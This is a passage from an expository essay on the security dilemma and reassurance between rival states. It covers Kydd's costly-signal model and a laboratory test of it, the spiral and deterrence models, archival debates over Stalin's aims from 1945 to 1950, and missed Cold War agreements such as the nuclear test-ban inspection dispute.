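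South Korea is weak evidence about armed rivals, however, because Park's government was a client seeking American support. Its payoff from cracking down on Communists therefore depended on Washington more than the model assumes. The theory also relies on a correlation between what a state wants at home and what it wants abroad. The paper finds that a moderate correlation is enough, but it gives no general way to tell which policies have it. It predicts that European observers would take a larger public role for Islam in Turkey as a bad sign, while observers in Islamist states would take it as a good one. Economic reform is an especially doubtful signal, because a greedy state would presumably like a more productive economy too. Releasing dissidents is better evidence, since it adds much less to a state's power.

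### A laboratory test

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model by paying people to play it. They recruited 321 subjects, almost all undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations over 18 laboratory sessions at Purdue University. In each game, the computer paired two players at random and made each either security-seeking or greedy. Security-seeking players earned more from mutual cooperation ($1 in the second round) than from cheating a cooperator ($0.67). For greedy players, those two payments were reversed. Both types got $0.33 from mutual defection and nothing for cooperating with a player who cheated.

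Each player knew their own type and the chance that their partner was security-seeking, which was a third, a half or two thirds. The first round was worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2 times as much as the second. After the first round, players saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type and stated how sure they were. A correct guess earned $0.50. They then played the second round.

The experimenters deliberately made the test easy for the theory. They combined three levels of trust with six sizes of first step, and in 14 of the 18 combinations the model predicted that two security-seeking players would always cooperate in the second round.

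As Kydd predicted, security-seeking players cooperated with each other in the second round most often when the first-round stakes were moderate. As the first-round stakes rose, greedy players stopped cooperating sooner than security-seeking players did. Security-seeking players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Players also became more confident in a partner who had cooperated at higher stakes.

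But players cooperated much less than the model predicted. Across all levels of trust, pairs of security-seeking players reached cooperation in the second round just over 40 per cent of the time at the best size of first step. With the highest initial trust, the figure peaked at 54 per cent. With the lowest, such pairs failed 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when the first stakes were in the middle range. Initial distrust therefore reduced cooperation more than Kydd's argument suggests.

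These players defected in 43.4 per cent of the cases where a security-seeking player would have done better to cooperate in the first round, given how the other subjects actually behaved. In one high-trust condition, cooperating in the first round was worth $0.91 on average and defecting $0.65. Fear of losing may explain some of these defections, but pessimism seems to have contributed too. When their partners cooperated, players who had defected raised their estimate by 0.189 on average, compared with 0.254 for those who had cooperated. The defectors also guessed the partner's type correctly only 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the cooperators. Both groups had chosen before seeing the partner's move, so they interpreted the same kind of evidence differently.

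Yoder and Haynes conclude that Kydd's mechanism reduces the security dilemma without removing it. They reject offensive realism as an account of what rational states must do, but think it may describe how some people behave.

The experiment is good evidence that people draw roughly the right inferences from costly signals, but weaker evidence on the dispute over extreme mistrust. Its lowest level of initial trust was one third, just above the level of about 0.30 at which reassurance fails in the basic model of Goldfien and his co-authors, so it did not test mistrust deep enough for that model to predict failure. The experimenters also set the stakes at random, and the players could neither look for a step of the right size nor build on it, as Kydd advises. Governments have time, advisers and the option of trying again. They also have more at stake than the players' dollar, which may not make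 them calmer.

### Risk and cost

The political scientist Philip Arena objected in a review of Kydd's book that its "costly signals" are really risky ones. In most of the literature, a costly signal is something a state does mainly to change its opponent's mind, and the state loses something by doing it. A state that cooperates in Kydd's first round may lose nothing, because if the rival cooperates too, both gain immediately. Arena also noted that states are more likely to take the first step when they expect the other to reciprocate.

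He is right about the payoffs. In the example above, a security-seeking state whose first step is returned earns the full reward for mutual cooperation, so it loses nothing by cooperating. Its rival can still infer its motives from that step. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, states that, as a general rule, a credible signal must be costly to a dishonest sender but need not be costly to an honest one. A greedy state that cooperates with a cooperative rival earns 1 when it could have earned 1.5. That loss makes the gesture believable, whether or not a peaceful state loses anything by making it.

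Still, the distinction matters in practice, because a risk grows with distrust of the rival while a fixed loss does not. A risky gesture is therefore most frightening where distrust is deepest, which is also where it is needed. If a state cooperates partly because it thinks well of its rival, as Arena's point about expectations implies, then a refusal may show only that it thinks badly of its rival. A rival that doesn't know how much it is trusted can't easily tell whether greed or fear caused the refusal. The domestic reforms discussed above avoid much of this difficulty because they remove most of the risk and leave the loss that only a greedy state would mind.

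Arena raised another problem, which is harder to answer. The reassurance model covers only how two states act towards each other, but Kydd's history often treats Soviet behaviour towards other countries as evidence of how Moscow would have treated the United States. American officials may have reasoned this way, and it may have been sensible, but the model provides no basis for it. A state could be greedy towards a weak neighbour and cautious towards a superpower.

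### Can a state read its rival's intentions?

Sebastian Rosato and other offensive realists think the search for reassuring signals is close to hopeless. They argue that a state can almost never be confident about another's intentions, and that the security dilemma prevents it from finding out. Frightened states won't make a gesture dangerous enough to prove good intentions, and a safe gesture proves little because greedy states will make it too while they wait for an opportunity.

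This is the Goldilocks problem again, generalized to all of world politics. Yoder and Haynes reply that Rosato's conclusion doesn't follow for rational states. Both types lose when a rival exploits them, but only a greedy state gives something up by not exploiting its rival. So there can be a range of useful signals, and a rational government can't ignore evidence just because it falls short of proof. The table above suggests that they, like Kydd, put this too strongly, since the range can vanish when a greedy state has enough to gain later. But the range exists often enough to refute the claim that intentions are always unreadable.

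Rosato also asks for more certainty than a government needs. In the earlier example, the state still saw a 32 per cent chance that its rival was greedy, yet the expected value of cooperating was about 0.40, while that of defecting was slightly below zero.

His pessimism is more persuasive when the stakes are very high. Suppose the loss from cooperating with a cheat is 9 instead of 0.9. The trust threshold then rises from 0.45 to about 0.89, and an estimate of 0.68 falls well short. To get from 0.30 to 0.89 in one step, the state would need to see a gesture that only about 5 per cent of greedy rivals would copy. A government in that position may behave just as an offensive realist would predict, even though it has drawn every inference correctly.

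Yoder has long defended the possibility of reassurance, but he now thinks that many models have made it look too easy. He emphasises changes in relative power. A rising state may behave well today because others can still punish it, so its good behaviour is little evidence of what it will do once they can't. Suppose that a greedy state in the model expects to grow stronger, so that its payoff from cheating in the second round is 3 instead of 1.5. With initial trust of 0.30, it will now copy any first step worth up to 1.15 times the second choice. A security-seeking state won't risk a step worth more than 1.0 times the second choice, so it has no acceptable first step that a greedy state wouldn't copy.

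In Yoder's account, reassurance is also difficult because states deal with each other on many issues at once. A government that compromises over fishing rights may be peaceful in general, or it may just not care about fishing. Greedy states have a strong incentive to present their concessions as typical and their hostile acts as exceptions. Yoder adds that many of the best-known reassuring gestures leave even an honest sender more vulnerable, so peaceful states hesitate, which makes it easier for greedy states to pass as peaceful. He says these barriers don't make reassurance impossible, but they usually make it harder than convincing a rival of one's willingness to fight.

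Trust in a rival's motives may also fail to produce cooperation. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) study two states that each receive their own, slightly imperfect information about whether military technology favours attack or defence. If it favours attack, even peaceful states do best by defecting, so a state whose information points clearly to attack will defect. A state with slightly better news fears that its rival may have received the worse news, so it defects as well. The same reasoning applies to states with progressively better news, and cooperation collapses even when each state is certain that the other is trustworthy and certain that the other thinks the same of it.

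The result depends on the assumption that defecting is fairly safe when a state is unsure what its rival knows. In many versions of the model, talking beforehand doesn't help. Yoder and Haynes object that Acharya and Ramsay let the states talk but not send costly signals. This is a fair objection to using the model against Kydd, although a signal about motives wouldn't obviously calm a state worried about weapons. Such a state would probably benefit more from shared technical information.

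Kydd's reassurance model assumes that each state sees clearly what the other did in the first round, but governments often don't. In a model with a single round of choices, Kydd found that tragic conflicts between security-seeking states should be a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that this need not be true when the states meet repeatedly. One side may mistake a cooperative act for a hostile one and retaliate, and the other, not knowing what its rival thought it saw, takes the retaliation as unprovoked. Tragic conflict can then remain fairly likely even when such mistakes become very rare. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) adds reassuring messages to a model of this kind, in which successive generations of players act on private and sometimes mistaken impressions. Even a small chance that the messages will leak turns those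 impressions into a public reputation, and relations can then settle into lasting peace or conflict.

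## Was Cold War hostility driven by mutual fear or by real expansion?

The Cold War may have been a lasting conflict that two peaceful states fell into through honest mistakes. The psychologist Charles Osgood and the sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought so in the early 1960s, while advocates of deterrence thought the Soviet Union really did want to expand. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, argued that the two camps had much the same values, methods and general view of international politics, but differed over Soviet intentions. He complained that Osgood's camp had assumed, while offering little or no evidence, that the Soviet Union was basically satisfied.

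### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Jervis (1976) compared the two positions in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. In the spiral model, hostility grows because each side mistakes the other's fear for aggression. When one state arms for protection, its rival takes alarm and arms too. The first state knows that it meant no harm, so it concludes that the rival must be hostile. In the deterrence model, hostility comes from an expansionist rival that reads concessions as weakness. It tests its opponents over something small and demands more if they give way, and it may not believe them when they finally decide to fight.

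The table draws on the premises that Glaser (1992) lists for the deterrence model in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*. The "defender" is the state choosing a policy.

| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| **The rival's aims** | Mainly its own security | Extensive expansion |
| **Common interests** | Large, since both would accept mutual security | Small |
| **How the rival sees the defender** | As a threat | As a satisfied power that means no harm |
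| **How the rival reads concessions** | As a sign of good intentions | As weakness |
| **Whether giving way on one issue hurts credibility on others** | Very little | A great deal |

How a rival reacts to a defender's weapons depends largely on how it already sees the defender. If it knows the defender is harmless, it has no reason to fear the weapons, and the defender can arm heavily without making an enemy, but a rival that is already afraid will take the same weapons as preparation for an attack.

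People who accept the spiral model recommend conciliation because they think threats will frighten a state that was only protecting itself. Those who accept the deterrence model recommend threats instead, warning that conciliation will encourage an aggressor. Bad results rarely settle the argument. If a threat makes the rival more belligerent, for example, a hardliner can say that the threat was too mild.

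MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching handout on Jervis's chapter, suggests that conciliation is most dangerous towards a strong aggressor that knows its claims are illegitimate, because it will assume that its threats produced the concession. The danger is greater if the concession is something like territory or industry, which would help the aggressor to take more. But the handout also suggests that appeasement may be safer than standing firm when an aggressor sincerely thinks itself innocent.

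### Rivals that are both greedy and afraid

Glaser objected that the models confuse how greedy a rival is with how insecure it is. The spiral model describes a rival that is insecure but not greedy, and the deterrence model describes one that is greedy but secure. The most important case they leave out is a rival that is both greedy and insecure. Concessions may tempt such a rival and threats may frighten it, so neither model's advice is safe.

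The military remedy is to prepare to defeat an attack while avoiding, where possible, forces suited to launching one. Glaser notes that a purely defensive strategy has most of the features of a cooperative policy even when a state adopts it alone. It can also suit a government that doesn't know whether its adversary is driven by fear or by expansionist aims.

He also suggested that a rival may change its behaviour even if its leaders learn nothing, because the defender's policy may strengthen one faction in the rival's government against another. A rival may also exaggerate its own insecurity because its institutions are bad at evaluating policy. A greedy state, for instance, may not recognise that its own conduct provoked the alliance it now fears.

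### How fear spirals without bias

Psychological explanations of spirals hold that leaders underestimate how aggressive their own conduct looks. Leaders believe that circumstances forced them to act and assume that the other side knows this, so they take its reaction for malice.

Jervis warned in 1968 against diagnosing bias too quickly. Osgood thought it irrational of Westerners to distrust whatever the Soviets praised, but Jervis replied that this distrust was logical for anyone who believed the Soviets were aggressive. Winston Churchill fitted each Nazi action into his existing beliefs much as Neville Chamberlain did, but Churchill's beliefs were correct.

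Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, showed that fear can spiral even between states that reason without error. In his model, each state knows its own motives and receives an imperfect private report about the other's. Depending on its report, a security-seeking state may be trusting or fearful, and its rival can't tell which. Each state decides whether to build arms and sees what the other has done, and then either may attack. Striking first brings an advantage, and without it two security-seeking states would have no reason to fight.

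Suppose that a state refrains from building arms only if it seeks security and has received a reassuring report about its rival. Out of 100 possible rivals, let 30 be security-seeking and trusting, 30 security-seeking and fearful, and 40 greedy. The chance that the rival is security-seeking is initially 60 per cent. If the rival builds, it must be one of the 70 that are fearful or greedy, of which 30 are security-seeking, so the chance falls to about 43 per cent. The observer should therefore think worse of the rival, even after fully allowing for the fact that frightened states also build. The observer may then start building too, which gives the rival the same reason to think worse of it.

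Suspicion grows here only because some security-seeking states would have held back. If fear made all of them build weapons, an observer would learn nothing from a buildup and the estimate would stay at 60 per cent. Restraint proves good intentions in this example. Kydd found that weak states, and states for which an arms race or a war would be very costly, are especially likely to hold back to send this signal.

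Another MIT OpenCourseWare handout uses the term "spiral model" only for conflicts driven by misperception and treats those that arise from security competition alone as tragedies. The distinction matters in practice because teaching leaders to correct their biases would do nothing to stop the spiral in Kydd's model.

### What an outsider should infer from a conflict

A tragic spiral is possible but not necessarily likely. Kydd argued in his 2005 book that seeing two states in conflict should make an outsider more doubtful that both were security-seeking, because conflict is more common when at least one is greedy.

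Suppose that each state is security-seeking with probability 0.7, independently of the other, and is otherwise greedy. The probability that both are security-seeking is then 0.49. If conflict is certain when either state is greedy and has a 0.2 chance of breaking out when neither is, the total probability of conflict is 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.2, or 0.608. Conflict between two security-seeking states accounts for only 0.098 of that. By Bayes' rule, the probability that both states are security-seeking, given that conflict has occurred, is 0.098 ÷ 0.608, or about 0.16.

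This doesn't tell the outsider whom to blame. With these numbers there is a 69 per cent chance that exactly one state is greedy, but it could be either. Officials inside one of the governments will probably feel less uncertain. If they are sure of their own side's motives, conflict should lower their estimate of the probability that the rival is not greedy from 0.70 to about 0.32. Officials on the other side, just as sure of their own motives, will reach the same conclusion about them. In a tragic conflict, where neither state is greedy, both groups would be wrong about each other even though their reasoning was sound.

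The result also depends on the assumed probabilities. Acemoglu and Wolitzky showed that tragic conflict can be fairly likely when states meet repeatedly. If the chance of conflict between two security-seeking states is 0.8 instead of 0.2, the probability that both states in a conflict are security-seeking falls only to 0.43. An outsider who began 95 per cent sure that each state was security-seeking would still think, after a conflict, that both probably were. Without evidence about the particular states, Kydd's inference is only a fairly weak reason to doubt that the Cold War was a tragedy.

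### The record from 1945 to 1950

In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) revisited the question using archives that had partly opened after the Soviet collapse. He needed documents because greed and fear can produce the same hostile act. If the Cold War was a security dilemma, we would expect leaders on both sides to have believed they were defending the status quo and to have welcomed ways to stabilise it. We would also expect the main obstacle to settling disputes to have been fear of exploitation rather than the disputes themselves.

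Poland is a good example of fear driving Soviet policy. German armies had advanced on Russia across Polish lands in both world wars. Franklin Roosevelt was willing to accept a loose form of Soviet control in Eastern Europe, and Churchill told the House of Commons in 1945 that Russia could have its security and Poland its independence. Both hoped for something like the position Finland later had. Jervis thinks the superpowers might have accepted this arrangement, but that it could not have lasted. Stalin tolerated almost no dissent, the local populations were deeply hostile to the Soviet Union, and local politicians were too weak to run a government that Moscow would accept without direct control. Moscow could therefore keep Poland friendly only by dominating it, and the buffer that protected the Soviet Union alarmed the West.

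In 1945 the Soviet Union demanded territory from Turkey and bases on the Turkish Straits. In 1946 it kept troops in northern Iran past the agreed withdrawal date. It backed down in both places after meeting resistance. A defender of Soviet policy could say that Moscow, like the Western powers, wanted Iranian oil, and that its demands on Turkey combined ordinary security concerns with a wish to restore the tsarist border. Jervis answers that success in either country would probably have led to further gains, and that Stalin could hardly have overlooked this.

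Nikita Khrushchev told a closed meeting of the Central Committee in June 1957 that the policy had been "literally a stupidity", because it drove Turkey and Iran towards the United States and Britain. This is the self-defeating result the spiral model predicts. But Khrushchev did not explain whether the Soviet Union should have wanted less or only made its demands more tactfully. His remark fits a frightened state no better than it fits Glaser's greedy state, which provokes an alliance against itself and then fears it.

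In June 1947 the United States offered Europe recovery aid under the Marshall Plan, without excluding the Soviet Union. According to Jervis, American officials had no real fear of a Soviet invasion of Western Europe at this stage, but worried that economic collapse would bring Communists to power through elections, subversion and unrest. Soviet delegates attended the first talks in Paris and then walked out, and Moscow made the East European governments refuse the aid. Scholars often argue that the plan greatly increased Stalin's fear, and Jervis lists two 1994 reports on Soviet documents among the works on this question. He also cites a March 1948 document in which Stalin expresses a different view, and reads it as evidence of general optimism and expansionism. The evidence about what Stalin felt therefore conflicts even in the episode that looks most like a spiral of mutual fear.

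The Berlin blockade fits either model. In June 1948 the Western powers introduced a new currency in their zones of Germany, a step towards a West German state, and the Soviet Union cut the land routes to West Berlin. Three years after the war, any Soviet government would have disliked the prospect of a revived Germany allied with the West. Yet Stalin chose a place where the West was weak, did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied the city, and lifted the blockade in May 1949 when the airlift succeeded. Jervis warns against blaming the Cold War on whichever side divided Germany. Both superpowers would have courted a united and neutral Germany, which would probably have sought nuclear weapons, and the division eventually gave each of them a stake in the status quo.

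Korea is the hardest case to explain by fear. Western leaders took the invasion of June 1950 as proof that Stalin would run high risks to expand. Soviet documents have since shown that he approved it only because he was convinced that the United States would not resist. He was therefore more cautious than Americans believed, but this hardly shows that he was more peaceful, because a state that wants only security has little reason to support an invasion just because it looks safe. Glaser, discussing Germany before 1914, points out that a desire for war is consistent with the spiral model if insecurity produced it. Jervis finds it difficult to explain Stalin's decision in Korea this way. Insecurity explains Mao Zedong's decision much better, since he entered the war because he thought American troops near his border would menace China.

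Stalin passed up some opportunities to expand, most obviously in Greece. Jervis thinks Stalin held back mainly where he expected a strong Western response, as the deterrence model would predict. Maxim Litvinov, a former Soviet foreign minister, privately told an American journalist in 1946 that Moscow would meet Western concessions with further demands. He was only one official, but he knew the government well and had no obvious reason to flatter American hardliners.

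### Jervis's later verdict

Jervis concluded that Stalin's outlook and behaviour were sufficient to explain the start of the Cold War, though perhaps not necessary. Even if Stalin mainly wanted security, probably only a complete American withdrawal from Western Europe and a compliant continent would have given it to him. He also needed foreign enemies to justify repression at home. No reasonable American promise would have persuaded him to forgo nuclear weapons while the capitalists knew how to make them.

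The deterrence model is wrong, however, about how Stalin saw the United States. His correspondence with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in the autumn of 1945 shows that he thought the Americans and British were hostile at heart and respected only strength. He knew that the Soviet Union was weak, but unlike the weak states in Kydd's model, he did not try to reassure anyone. He told Molotov that giving in to intimidation would achieve nothing serious. Glaser's insecure greedy state describes Stalin's Soviet Union better than either of the original models.

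Jervis distinguishes two possible Soviet fears. Soviet leaders worried that the West would block their advances, but that is not the fear behind a security dilemma. The evidence that they expected an attack is weaker, partly because Soviet papers on the Western threat are often vague. Whatever fear of attack Stalin had seems to have made him more careful. The archives have revealed no serious Soviet plan for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

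American leaders would gladly have kept the world as it was in 1945, but they didn't believe it would stay that way. The first official statement of American aims in the Cold War, adopted in 1948, called for reducing Soviet power and changing how the Soviet government behaved abroad. Covert action and psychological warfare followed. Jervis believes that fear drove this policy, but that its effects were indistinguishable from expansion.

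He called the result a "deep" security dilemma. Better information about motives could bring the two sides together in an ordinary security dilemma, but in a deep one no available arrangement would make them safe, even if both are willing to give up expansion in exchange for safety. He traced this to a clash between two social systems, in which each side believed the world could not stay divided between them forever. Even this description may be too kind to the Soviet leaders, who did not want mutual security if it meant accepting the status quo.

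Jervis saw a more ordinary security dilemma in the later arms race and in the long delay before the superpowers formally accepted the division of Europe. He thought understanding could have reduced the tension in both cases, but he did not think it could have ended the Cold War before Soviet beliefs changed. This conclusion surprised even his admirers, because he had done so much to explain the security dilemma. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, the historian Francis Gavin recalls asking him what would count as a security dilemma if the Cold War did not.

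### Was American mistrust justified?

Kydd reached a similar conclusion about Moscow and a more favourable one about Washington. *The Origins of Mistrust*, the chapter on 1945–50 in his 2005 book, defends the traditional account, in which a security-minded and at first fairly trusting United States faced a suspicious and probably expansionist Soviet Union. In his account, American trust fell justifiably as evidence of Soviet conduct accumulated. Canadian and West European leaders were also alarmed, which Jervis considers a problem for the view that American officials invented the threat.

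Philip Arena objected that Kydd's model should also cast doubt on US motives. In the model, stronger states are more likely to expand, whatever value they place on exploiting a cooperative rival. The United States had an unprecedented military advantage in 1945, so an outsider who knew only the balance of power should have suspected Washington first. In the model, states also judge an open rival, such as the United States, more accurately than a closed one. Kydd gives some evidence that Soviet leaders did not think the United States was security-seeking, which Arena found hard to reconcile with the claim that it was security-seeking.

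Kydd can reply that power affects only a state's initial estimate of its rival's motives, and that the state should then revise this estimate based on the rival's conduct. The United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, and never used its nuclear monopoly to force Soviet troops out of Eastern Europe. This is decent evidence that its aims were limited, although soldiers and their families wanted the troops home, so a greedier government might also have had to demobilise. Jervis notes that Soviet archives cannot refute claims about American motives.

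Arena also objects that trust in these models is specific to a pair of states, and this applies to both superpowers. Britain and the Soviet Union could both have had good reason to view the United States differently from each other. Likewise, Stalin could have been greedy towards Iran and still have kept a bargain with Washington because he was afraid to break it.

Kydd would not call that bargain trust. He makes a strong case for American mistrust of the promises that mattered most in 1945, which concerned how Stalin would treat weaker countries. His case is less strong for mistrusting an arms agreement between the superpowers, especially one with Stalin's successors.

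## Did mistrust cost the superpowers agreements that both wanted?

Within two weeks of Stalin's death in March 1953, his successors offered to settle disputes with the West. In *Anatomy of Mistrust*, Larson argues that Soviet and American goals were often complementary from then on, and that the two sides should have been able to reach agreements. She thinks the lost opportunities helped bankrupt the Soviet Union, seriously damaged the American economy and left the world with more nuclear weapons.

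### What would prove a missed opportunity

To prove that the superpowers missed an opportunity in Larson's sense, a historian has to name terms that both governments preferred, or would have preferred, to no agreement. The historian must also show that someone could plausibly have proposed those terms and got both governments to accept them, and that mistrust prevented the agreement. Larson is arguing against "hard-core" realists, who think that rivals fail to agree because their interests really conflict.

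The words "would have preferred" make the definition broader than it looks. In the hydrogen bomb example, two security-seeking states, each only 70 per cent sure that the other is also security-seeking, both build the weapon. They would have chosen restraint had they been certain. Larson could call this a missed opportunity, and Kydd could agree while denying that anyone had made a mistake. To show that leaders judged badly, Larson also needs evidence that they misread the signals they had.

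Larson explains such misreading with social psychology. Policymakers who already distrust a rival tend to explain away its concessions, either as tricks to make them lower their guard or as moves forced by weakness. The concessions therefore don't improve their view of the rival's motives, and they go on taking its hostile acts at face value.

Some discounting is reasonable. In the earlier example of reassurance, a step that only 20 per cent of greedy states would copy raised trust from 0.30 to 0.68. If weakness would have driven 90 per cent of greedy states to take the step, trust should still rise, but only to about 0.32. Someone who would have treated a refusal as proof of bad faith cannot consistently treat acceptance as no evidence. Historians can check for this bias when a government has said in advance what would convince it.

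People also miss good agreements for reasons other than mistrust. In *Lose-Lose Agreements in Interdependent Decision Making*, Thompson and Hrebec describe how people with compatible interests often don't realize it and settle for an outcome that is worse for both sides. So even a clear case of a lost agreement would not show that mistrust was to blame.

### After Stalin, 1953–1955

On 15 March 1953 the new Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said that his country could peacefully settle any dispute with another country, including the United States. President Eisenhower answered on 16 April by asking for deeds, such as a truce in Korea, the release of prisoners still held from the Second World War, and a treaty to end the occupation of Austria. *Pravda* printed his speech in full, with a critical reply that did not rule out talks. In May Churchill called for a summit, but Eisenhower was reluctant.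 The Korean armistice followed in July.

Germany was the most important issue, and the case for a missed opportunity there is weak. Washington wanted a rearmed West Germany in the Western alliance, while Moscow wanted above all to prevent that and had proposed a united, neutral Germany. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, feared neutrality more than continued division. In June 1953 Soviet tanks crushed a workers' uprising in East Germany, which made it even harder for Moscow to loosen its hold there. It is difficult to name any terms for Germany that both superpowers would have preferred to division, however much they trusted each other.

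Agreement on Austria was easier to reach. At a conference in Berlin in early 1954, the Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, insisted on keeping some troops in Austria until Germany had a peace treaty. He dropped this condition in February 1955, and on 15 May the four occupying powers signed the Austrian State Treaty. Their troops left that autumn and Austria declared itself neutral. Since the powers reached this agreement, any opportunity they missed lay in what might have followed it.

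The treaty offers a test of bias because Eisenhower had named it two years earlier as a sign of Soviet sincerity. But his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, largely credited it to Western firmness. Firmness may well have helped, but by the reasoning above, the Americans should still have thought at least a little better of Soviet intentions. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021), a study of nine Soviet attempts at reassurance, classes the American assessment of the treaty as incorrect.

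He reaches the same conclusion about the American response to a Soviet arms proposal of 10 May 1955. The Soviet Union had accepted much of a British and French plan, including ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million troops each for itself, the United States and China. It also proposed stationing inspectors at ports, railway junctions, airfields and main roads. In September the United States put a reservation on all its earlier disarmament positions. Khrushchev still seems to have resented this in July 1963, when he received the American negotiator Averell Harriman in Moscow. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev complained that the West had rejected its own proposals as soon as Moscow accepted them, citing control posts as his example.

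Even if the Americans misread Soviet intentions, they may not have missed an agreement they would have wanted. The Soviet plan would also have banned nuclear weapons and closed foreign bases, and in it the Soviets conceded that a government might hide atomic weapons from inspectors. The United States relied on its bombs and bases to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe, so it had good reason to refuse those terms even from a government it trusted fairly well. A narrower bargain over troops and inspection posts is a better candidate for a missed agreement, although Larson would still have to show that both governments could have accepted it.

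### From Sputnik to the U-2, 1957–1960

After Sputnik, Khrushchev boasted about his missiles while offering concessions. In January 1958 his government announced a cut of 300,000 troops. An analysis published by the U.S. Department of State concluded that he evidently hoped to calm Western anxieties and hold back Western military preparations. Larson describes this sort of discounting of concessions. The analysts may have been right about his aim, but they could infer little about his motives from it, since a frightened government would also want its rival to arm less.

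Khrushchev gave Americans other reasons for suspicion. In November 1958 he demanded that the Western powers leave West Berlin within six months. He let the deadline pass, but the two sides had a real conflict of interest over Berlin that trust alone would not have removed.

Americans did not automatically distrust Soviet moves either. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced a much larger cut of 1.2 million troops, against the wishes of many of his officers, and Bowen concludes that the Americans assessed this move correctly. He argues that policymakers believe a reassuring signal when the leader sending it visibly risks his own position, for instance by defying the army. American policymakers judged correctly in five of his nine cases, and three of their four errors date from 1955 and 1956. If Bowen is right, Americans dismissed the earlier offers partly because those offers seemed to carry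 little political risk for Soviet leaders at home.

The talks on banning nuclear tests came closest to success in these years. The Soviet Union announced at the end of March 1958 that it would stop testing, and the United States and Britain joined a moratorium that autumn. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, use declassified American documents to trace what followed. Experts from both sides agreed that 170 control posts could detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The open question was how often inspectors would need to visit the sites of suspicious tremors to tell earthquakes from bombs.

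Then, in January 1959, American scientists announced that new data showed underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than previously thought. Dulles warned that the Soviets would see this as a breach of faith, and they did call it a diversion. They were right to challenge the figures, because Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. The work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the error. The extra American demands therefore began with a mistake in seismology, and mistrust made the mistake harder to correct. By December Eisenhower was publicly complaining of "politically guided" Soviet experts.

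Even so, the two sides moved closer in early 1960. The United States proposed to ban all tests except underground explosions below about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union agreed on condition that both sides also suspend these smaller tests while they studied how to detect them. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed any suspension without controls, but Eisenhower accepted one for a year, knowing it was risky. His decision fits poorly with Larson's picture of American leaders who refused offers because they feared a trap.

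Eisenhower and Khrushchev were to settle the number of inspections and the length of the suspension at a summit in Paris that May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed. Mistrust was partly to blame, because Eisenhower was sending aircraft to find out what missiles Khrushchev really had. It is less clear whether the flight prevented a treaty. In July the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, while the West was asking for 20. Eisenhower had only eight months left in office when the summit failed, could not commit his successor, and faced conservative senators who wanted an ironclad system of controls.

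### The inspection numbers, 1962–1963

The gap had narrowed greatly by the time John F. Kennedy and Khrushchev returned to the question. The table, based on the American and Soviet documents discussed below, gives the annual number of inspections on Soviet territory.

| Date | Western demand | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| **July 1960** | 20 | 3 |
| **November 1961** | 12 to 20 | None |
| **December 1962** | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
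| **April 1963** | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| **July 1963** | Inspection in principle, with no number pressed | None |

On 19 December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy and accepted two or three inspections. He thought Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, had told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that between two and four would be enough. Kennedy (1963) answered in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten.

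Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, insisted that nobody could have misunderstood him, but his own account suggests how someone might have. In late October he had rejected two or three inspections and promised that the Soviets would find the Americans reasonable if they accepted the principle. At their next meeting, in November, Kuznetsov reminded him that he had spoken of a "small" number. To clarify what "small" meant, Dean explained that the Americans had wanted one inspection for every five unidentified tremors, or 12 for the 60 a year that Soviet scientists had estimated, but that better instruments now allowed a lower figure, nearer to eight or ten than to two or three.

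The Soviets apparently had a second source for the smaller number. A Soviet contact named Zhukov told Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who visited Moscow that December, that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had also said two or three would do. Rusk's record of Cousins's report, *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*, includes Zhukov's claim that Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked" when Kennedy refused.

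Each side also measured concessions from a different starting point, so Kennedy and Khrushchev could each sincerely believe that he had moved and the other had not. Kennedy pointed out in his letter that the Americans had come down from between 12 and 20 inspections, and that he had hoped for an equivalent move from Moscow, which had earlier offered two or three. Khrushchev started from his position of November 1961, when he had withdrawn that offer and refused all inspections. On 7 January he told Kennedy that he still thought inspection unnecessary and had taken a serious step towards Kennedy's position.

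The few inspections in dispute did matter. Suppose that 60 unidentified tremors occur in a year and five of them are secret explosions. If inspectors choose sites at random and recognise every explosion they visit, three inspections have a 23 per cent chance of catching at least one. Five have a 36 per cent chance, and seven have a 47 per cent chance. But if there were only 30 tremors, still including five explosions, three inspections would have a 43 per cent chance. The number worth demanding therefore depended heavily on how many Soviet earthquakes resembled bombs, which was the figure the Americans had got wrong. Intelligence about likely test sites would have improved all these odds. Dean also made a political argument, that a government with only two or three inspections would use just one because it would never dare to run out.

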